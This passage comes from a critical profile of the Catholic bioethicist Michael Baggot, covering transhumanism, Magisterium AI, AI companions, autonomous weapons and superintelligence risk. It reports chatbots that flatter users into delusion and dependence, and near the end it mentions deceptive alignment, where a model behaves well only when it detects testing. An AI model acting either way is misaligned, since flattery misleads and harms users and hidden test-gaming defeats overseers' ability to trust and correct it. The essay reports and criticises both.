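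Thomism doesn't remove the difficulty altogether, since Thomists disagree among themselves. Jensen and Austriaco both argue from human nature but still disagree about enhancing healthy people. Sandberg's "Thomist transhumanist" was also not entirely a joke, since Baggot himself would let medicine take people beyond the healthy norm for their species.

### Theosis and Lincoln Cannon's reply

Baggot's alternative to the posthuman future is theosis, the Christian doctrine that human beings come to share in God's life through grace. He often points out that transhumanism's vocabulary was originally religious. In the *Paradiso*, Dante coined the verb *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", for an experience of heaven that he could not put into words. An 1814 English translation rendered it as "transhuman". The biologist Julian Huxley later recast the idea in secular terms as evolution directed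 by humans.

In the *Nova et Vetera* article, Baggot reads modern transhumanism as a secular eschatology, a doctrine of last things without God. He draws on the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who lost her fundamentalist faith, took up the ideas of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and then noticed how alike the two were. Her Bible school had taught her to expect a millennial kingdom, and Kurzweil promised a technological "singularity" that would bring digital immortality. Baggot thinks the longing is sound but technology can't satisfy it. As he put it in the National Catholic Register, theosis is mainly a matter of growing in virtue and responding to the Holy Spirit, and it is open to everybody, "not only the most physically fit and cognitively acute". Expensive enhancements can't be open to everybody in this way. But theosis answers the transhumanist only if it is true, so it will appeal mostly to people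 who already believe, or are willing to consider, that God exists and gives grace.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, replied to the article within weeks. In *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (Cannon, 2024), he complained that Baggot criticises part of transhumanism while often writing as if it were the whole. Baggot mentions forerunners such as the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, but no Mormon or Christian transhumanists of today. He does call the movement "largely secular", and Cannon allows that Baggot sometimes qualifies his claims. The omission still matters because religious transhumanists deny that people must choose between grace and technology, which makes them the obvious test of whether Baggot's two kinds of transcendence compete.

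Cannon agreed with Baggot on many points. He accepted that secular transhumanists often behave religiously without recognising it, that some of them disdain the body or confuse happiness with pleasure, and that they neglect people's need for grace. He welcomed Baggot's openness to longer lives and shared his view that atheist transhumanism requires more faith than Christianity does. He was most enthusiastic about theosis, which he called Christianity's "most powerful and utterly essential doctrine".

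They mean rather different things by it. Cannon is a materialist who thinks belief in an immaterial soul and a supernatural heaven is escapist. He sees life-extending technology as a way to put faith into action, expects people to become God through technology and grace together, and thinks uploading a mind can be consistent with reverence for the body. Baggot thinks technology may keep someone healthy while grace changes him, but cannot bring about that change itself.

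Baggot does not seem to have answered Cannon directly. In an explainer in the National Catholic Register a year later, he names the Mormon Transhumanist Association and the Christian Transhumanist Association, and says that they see technology as a crucial tool for traditional Christian goals. He then returns to leading transhumanists who consider their movement an improvement on religion, and quotes More on religion's "sheer falsity and irrationality". He thus corrects the omission Cannon complained about, but does not address his argument.

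### Editing with and against transhumanists

Many readers first encountered Baggot through *Enhancement Fit for Humanity*, a collection Routledge published in 2022. He was its chief editor, working with Alberto García Gómez, Alberto Carrara and Tham. The book is about what kind of enhancement would suit human beings in an age of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and it draws particularly on the Catholic tradition.

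Eighteen people wrote the book's 17 chapters. Four scientific chapters cover therapeutics, memory and cognitive enhancement, and doping in sport. Eight are on philosophy, two are on law and society, and the last three are on Buddhist, Islamic and Jewish views. Several contributors were Baggot's colleagues in Rome, and Elena Postigo Solana had directed the Madrid congress, but none of the three Oxford philosophers wrote for the book. Tham's chapter warns against the temptations of perfection, but Austriaco's defends therapeutic enhancements, so the book isn't uniformly hostile to enhancement. Baggot's own chapter, "A Thomistic Assessment of Contemporary Transhumanism as a Postmodern, Secular, Liberal Movement", takes its main terms from the title of his thesis.

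He has worked more directly with transhumanists since then. He sits on the editorial review boards of the *International Journal of Technoethics* and the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, whose executive director is James Hughes, hosts the second journal. In the Nanovic Institute essay, Baggot names Hughes among the thinkers whom the Oxford centres influenced to promote radical enhancement. Baggot's seat on the journal's board suggests that he and the institute take each other seriously, though it doesn't mean he supports the institute's views. He has also appeared in more critical company, joining a panel called "Transhumanism: The Last Heresy?" at the Catholic University of America in May 2025, the Catholic Review reported.

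Baggot has also written a chapter, "Theology of the Enhanced Body", for a book Hughes co-edited. His CV lists the book as *Religion and Human Enhancement in Western Traditions*, forthcoming in 2025. The publisher renamed it *Theology of Human Enhancement in Western Traditions* (Hughes, Umbrello and Calì, 2026) and planned to release it on 14 March 2026. A German bookseller later gave the date as 15 July, and IndiePubs gives 15 November. The book may have only just come out, unless the date has slipped again.

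Baggot has also written his own book on transhumanism, a Thomistic evaluation of the movement, but it has apparently not been published. The Angelicum profile from about 2024 describes the manuscript as "under review", and in March of that year he joked that he hoped it would arrive before the singularity. His 2025 CV doesn't list it, even among his forthcoming work, and the only book in his Catholic News Agency biography is the Routledge collection.

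## How did his work turn to artificial intelligence?

Baggot began speaking on artificial intelligence while his book on transhumanism was under review. His CV from the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum lists seven talks between 2020 and 2022, all on transhumanism or enhancement. The first listed talk with AI in its title, on the search for meaning and happiness in the age of AI, took place in Madrid on 28 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out.

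In 2024, four of his 13 listed talks had AI in the title. In April he gave the keynote, "AI: Challenges and Opportunities for the Church", at a forum in Rome. In May he gave a talk called "Learning to Love Humans in the AI Apocalypse" at a conference in Montenegro on existential threats to humanity. A week earlier, he had joined a panel at the Vatican called "Beyond the Doom and Boom Binary", a title that describes his own position fairly well.

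His talk at the University of Notre Dame on 26 September 2024 shows how his work on AI grew out of his work in bioethics. The Irish Rover, a student newspaper, reported in *Priest-Bioethicist Gives Talk on "AI, Transhumanism, and Human Flourishing"* (2024) that he began with the fake photograph of Pope Francis in a huge white coat. The audience recognised it at once but missed the flaws, such as glasses that melted into the pope's skin. Baggot then turned to medicine, where he thought AI could make care more precise and preventive. But he feared that companies would use data about patients' brain activity to sell them things, and that patients might refuse care from systems they could not understand. He also warned about emotional attachment to chatbots, and finished with transhumanism, Dante and the saints.

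In January 2025, he explained the connection in *Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Baggot told the host, Gus Docker, that people usually disagree less about a technology than about the view of the human person behind it. He also thought that people treat machines as human because they have long described humans as machines. His objection to uploading minds also applies to chatbots, which he expects to imitate people increasingly well without ever having an inner life.

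### The Builders AI Forum and Magisterium AI

Baggot's fourth AI talk of 2024 was "Why the Catholic Church needs to be a leader on AI", a keynote at the first Builders AI Forum, a gathering of Catholics who develop, fund or use AI. His CV gives the date as 24 October 2025, but the year must be a slip for 2024. The same entry names the event as the 2024 forum, and in January 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute that it had taken place in the Vatican Gardens a few months earlier. He said he had talked about AI in physical, mental and spiritual health care. When he drew up the CV, he had a chapter forthcoming on the "virtuous use" of AI in those three kinds of care. The Catholic Information Center lists the book it belongs to, *Emerging Issues in Catholic Bioethics*, as a 2026 publication.

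The forum met again at the Pontifical Gregorian University on 6–7 November 2025, with about 200 people from 160 organisations, according to Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum*. Pope Leo sent greetings, and wrote in the Holy See Press Office's *Message of the Holy Father* (2025) that the question was also "who we are becoming through the technologies we build". Baggot, who says he is part of the forum, took the message to mean that building AI can be a vocation.

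Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, reported for the Catholic news site Crux that the forum's founder is Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes Magisterium AI. Longbeard has sponsored Crux for many years. Baggot has appeared publicly with Sanders and is a member of the advisory board, so he discusses the product as one of its advisers. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had given "advice and some guidance" but could not take credit for the whole system.

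Magisterium AI answers questions, such as why Catholics pray the rosary, with a short response and footnotes to Church documents, which the user can open and read in full. Baggot described it to On Point as "a kind of digital librarian". He remembers that he could have used one when he was exploring Catholicism as an agnostic, because he would open a Vatican website, find a long list of Latin titles, and not know where to start.

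Some Catholics worry that such tools will displace prayer and parish life. The Catholic Register (2026) reported that several people at an AI symposium in Calgary feared believers would ask a chatbot to compose a prayer instead of praying themselves. Baggot agreed that this was "certainly a concern". He said people need teaching about personal prayer, and he hoped that the spiritual writers in the system would lead them to it. He added that the temptation is older than AI, since St. John of the Cross had warned against reading endlessly about the spiritual life without living it. The team often discusses how to send users from the documents to a living parish, though he admitted that this "off-ramping" would always be hard.

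In his reply, he described what the makers want but gave no figures on what users do. The librarian comparison also makes the product sound slightly better than it is. Unlike a librarian, who hands over the book, Magisterium AI also supplies a summary, and many people will stop there. The number of users who open the documents or visit a church would be a better test of his answer than the board's intentions.

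Baggot firmly rules out one use of AI, hearing confessions, because the sacrament requires a priest. When Docker asked whether he was predicting that machines would never be able to do such work or saying that they shouldn't do it, he said both. In his view, a system might be more patient than some priests and available all night, but with no inner life it could not take part in a mutual exchange.

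### Artificial intimacy

Baggot's most developed work on AI concerns what he calls artificial intimacy, meaning emotional or romantic attachment to chatbots. He was talking about it by the autumn of 2024. In September 2025 he gave a keynote on it at an AI ethics conference in Edinburgh. Catholic News Agency (2025) reported the keynote as a "grave warning". He also wrote two articles on the subject that autumn.

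*The Quest for Connection in AI Companions* (Baggot 2025) is the longer paper. It appeared in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, where he is on the editorial review board, and the journal accepted it six days after receiving it. It starts with how companies train and sell chatbots. Users prefer answers that agree with them, and their feedback teaches the system to agree more. Flattered users stay longer and keep paying. Social media companies competed for attention to sell advertising, and Baggot thinks companion apps have extended this "attention economy" into an "affection economy", in which a company that has gained someone's affection can influence what that person buys and how they vote. He had earlier given the example, at Notre Dame, of a digital lover who compliments the user while suggesting a candidate.

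He also describes how some users slide into delusion. A user mentions an idea he only half believes, perhaps a mathematical theory, and the chatbot tells him that he has seen what others missed. When he doubts it, the chatbot reassures him more insistently. If he tells his family, they will probably point out the flaws, which may bring him to his senses or persuade him that they are envious and that only the chatbot understands him.

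The worst cases Baggot discusses involve teenagers. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after a role-playing relationship with a Character.AI bot turned romantic. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. Raine's case matters to the argument because ChatGPT is a general assistant, so rules that cover only companion apps would not apply to it.

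These cases show that such harm can happen, but not how often. Baggot writes that users bring their own histories to the software, that it would be unfair to blame AI alone, and that chatbots may "exacerbate" troubles they are supposed to relieve. He cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness in the short term, and he thinks they could help trauma victims or neurodivergent people practise social skills. He also notes that people with strong friendships are more likely to benefit from an AI companion, because their friends can correct its advice, but the people most drawn to one often have no such friends.

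For children, Baggot wants AI systems that do not claim a personal history, profess feelings for the user or invite sexual talk. He also proposes certification before release, outside auditors, and software that detects a dangerous conversation, interrupts it and directs the user to human help. In *How should we approach AI companionship?* (2025), an explainer for Catholic News Agency, he adds that companies which refuse to adopt sound design principles should be legally and financially liable for the harm. He praised California's new law on companion chatbots as a possible model. He was also at the US Senate when two Democrats and two Republicans announced the GUARD Act, a bill to limit minors' access to AI companions, and heard three families testify.

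In the explainer, Baggot goes further than either measure and asks companies not to build systems that "express affection for users" of any age. He reasons that old people, those with social anxiety and anyone who has just had his heart broken can become dependent too. But expressing affection is most of what a companion app does, so this would come close to abolishing the product. His request is also hard to reconcile with his concession in the journal article that feeling appreciated by a system can give people the confidence to face others. A defender of the apps would say that adults may judge that trade-off for themselves. Baggot would probably answer that a business built on dependence leaves them in a poor position to judge.

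### Work, weapons and embryos

Baggot expects the jobs that last to be those that depend on human presence. He borrows the term "connective labor" from Allison Pugh for what good nurses, doctors and teachers do when they make another person feel seen. He stressed in an On Point episode that this work is also good for the worker. Hearing a good confession, for example, makes him want to be braver or humbler. He said that people could "never automate it away".

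That is doubtful as a forecast, and his own writing on companions is the best evidence against it. Many people already take their troubles to chatbots, and an employer or a health service may decide that a cheap imitation of care is good enough. The claim is stronger if he means that the imitation lacks something that matters, but that would only be a reason to protect these jobs, not evidence that anyone will.

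He uses AI to critique the weak points in his drafts and has his students do the same. He hopes that software that writes up medical notes will give doctors more time with each patient, provided that hospitals don't fill the time saved with more patients. In education, he would like AI to take over some of the drilling so that teachers have more time for seminars and tutorials. He still wants students to write their own papers, because he thinks they learn by writing them.

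Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are one of the few things Baggot rules out. He argues that they obscure who is responsible for a killing, which makes abuses hard to correct, and that they keep soldiers from seeing the enemy as human. Supporters say the weapons save soldiers' lives. Baggot replies that they save lives on the side that owns them, and so weaken that side's reasons to seek peace. Another defence is that a machine might decide more rationally than a frightened soldier. He told the Future of Life Institute that this view of machines was false or partial, and that he wanted "weak frail limited human beings" to take full responsibility for their decisions even if machines were more rational. He sees handing over the decision as part of the wrong, so his argument will not persuade anyone who cares only about the number of deaths.

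In the summer of 2026, Baggot discussed embryo screening in a Council on Foreign Relations webinar, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. Companies now offer to use AI to sort large numbers of IVF embryos by their likely health, height or intelligence. Baggot objected that clinics freeze or destroy the embryos that parents reject. He had already argued with Savulescu about choosing the best child. AI allows that choice to be made among more embryos, but the argument is largely the same. He also criticised the use of AI to assess whether someone is mentally fit to use the Sarco suicide pod, and to help decide who gets a job or a loan. He fears that these systems define people by their past, or by the record of people like them, when anyone can change.

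Baggot sees a place for Catholics in the technology industry. "I want the Catholic engineers," he told The Catholic Register in January 2026, adding that he also wanted Catholic computer scientists and politicians. He said he had met good people at the big technology companies who were looking for moral guidance.

### Superintelligence and catastrophic risk

Docker asked Baggot about uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning a system more intelligent than any person and out of line with human preferences. Baggot called it "definitely an important concern". He does not believe that AI can become conscious, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because a system without a conscience to restrain it might pursue the goals its makers gave it with consequences they never foresaw.

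He thinks people would lose control gradually, by handing over one human responsibility after another, in war, government or moral judgement, because the machine seemed more objective. He said he was no prophet and could not tell what the outcome would look like or how long it would take.

He returned to the subject in Catholic Futurist's *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, a podcast recorded at a Builders AI Forum, evidently the one in November 2025. The other guests were John-Clark Levin of Kurzweil Technologies and William Jones of the Future of Life Institute. Levin worried most about AI that could design a virus deadlier and more contagious than natural ones. Jones feared a slow transfer of decisions to machines, a concern close to Baggot's own. Baggot said that fear of a rival power getting ahead might lead decent people to build autonomous weapons against their principles, which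 he called "a kind of existential gamble". He added that even if humanity avoided destroying itself with weapons, it could be lulled into a parallel world of artificial relationships.

The three differed most in what they asked for. Levin wanted Pope Leo to mediate between the United States and China, and described a call for a treaty on red lines in AI development. Jones wanted people to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Baggot hoped for a "collaborative framework" that would at least get the major powers to see that recklessness served none of them. He did not give a probability of catastrophe or a timeline in either podcast, or propose a policy for superintelligence such as a pause or a treaty. An audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar asked about a proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040, but the moderator gave the question to another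 panellist.

Baggot's account fits the dangers that come from human choices, and his remedy is for people to keep the responsibility that is properly theirs. It applies less well to what Levin described as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing because it detects that it is being tested. People determined to stay in charge could still be fooled. Preventing that takes technical work as well as virtue, and Baggot has said little about it.

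When Docker brought up Ray Kurzweil's quip that God does not exist "yet", Baggot answered that a created creator is a contradiction in terms. He sees something healthy in the longing for a wiser power, but he thinks a godlike AI would be an idol, and a risky one, because people would project their defects and biases onto it along with their ideals.

### Commenting on *Magnifica Humanitas*

In January 2026, while Catholics were waiting for Pope Leo's encyclical, Baggot told The Catholic Register he hoped the pope would address artificial intimacy and contrast it with friendship and closeness to God. He also wanted governments and companies to stop AI systems from exploiting minors, neurodivergent people and the elderly. He thought the pope could also speak about the promise of AI in health care and education.

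On 2 June, a week after the document was published, he discussed it on On Point with a largely non-Catholic audience. He presented it as a successor to *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial labour, and denied that it was hostile to technology. His favourite passage was section 111, where the pope tells developers that good design can share in the Creator's work. He welcomed the pope's criticism of transhumanism and added his own view that transhumanists are "settling for too little".

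In both broadcasts, Baggot returned to Pope Leo's passage on new forms of slavery. He applied it to miners who dig out rare earths in dangerous conditions and to workers who label violent and sexual material so that others never have to see it. He had not mentioned either group in January. He admitted in the webinar that he and a colleague had recently been discussing how to keep students thinking for themselves, and had realised that they seldom thought about such workers. He had most hoped the encyclical would address artificial intimacy. On the radio he repeated his own argument about the affection economy, but did not cite the pope for it.

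The presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, said that Leo XIII had also called for an economy that served human dignity, yet inequality stayed rampant, and asked how this letter would do better. Baggot replied that the Church supplies the principles and leaves politicians to apply them. He said that regulation has a role, but that with an impoverished view of the person "no amount of regulation will work". He put much of his hope in talking to the companies, and was about to fly to California for a panel with Chloe Lubinski, who leads the dialogue with wisdom traditions at the AI company Anthropic.

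In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, he reported that people at leading AI labs were thinking seriously about how to put the pope's principles into practice, though he said his view was limited. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, was more guarded, saying that companies vary widely and that the decision often depends mainly on cost.

Baggot's experience with companion apps supports Green. He had said on Catholic Futurist that the cynical, "perhaps realistic" explanation for the companies' new safety measures was that they had begun to face laws and financial penalties. If so, regulation did some good there before anyone's view of the person had changed.
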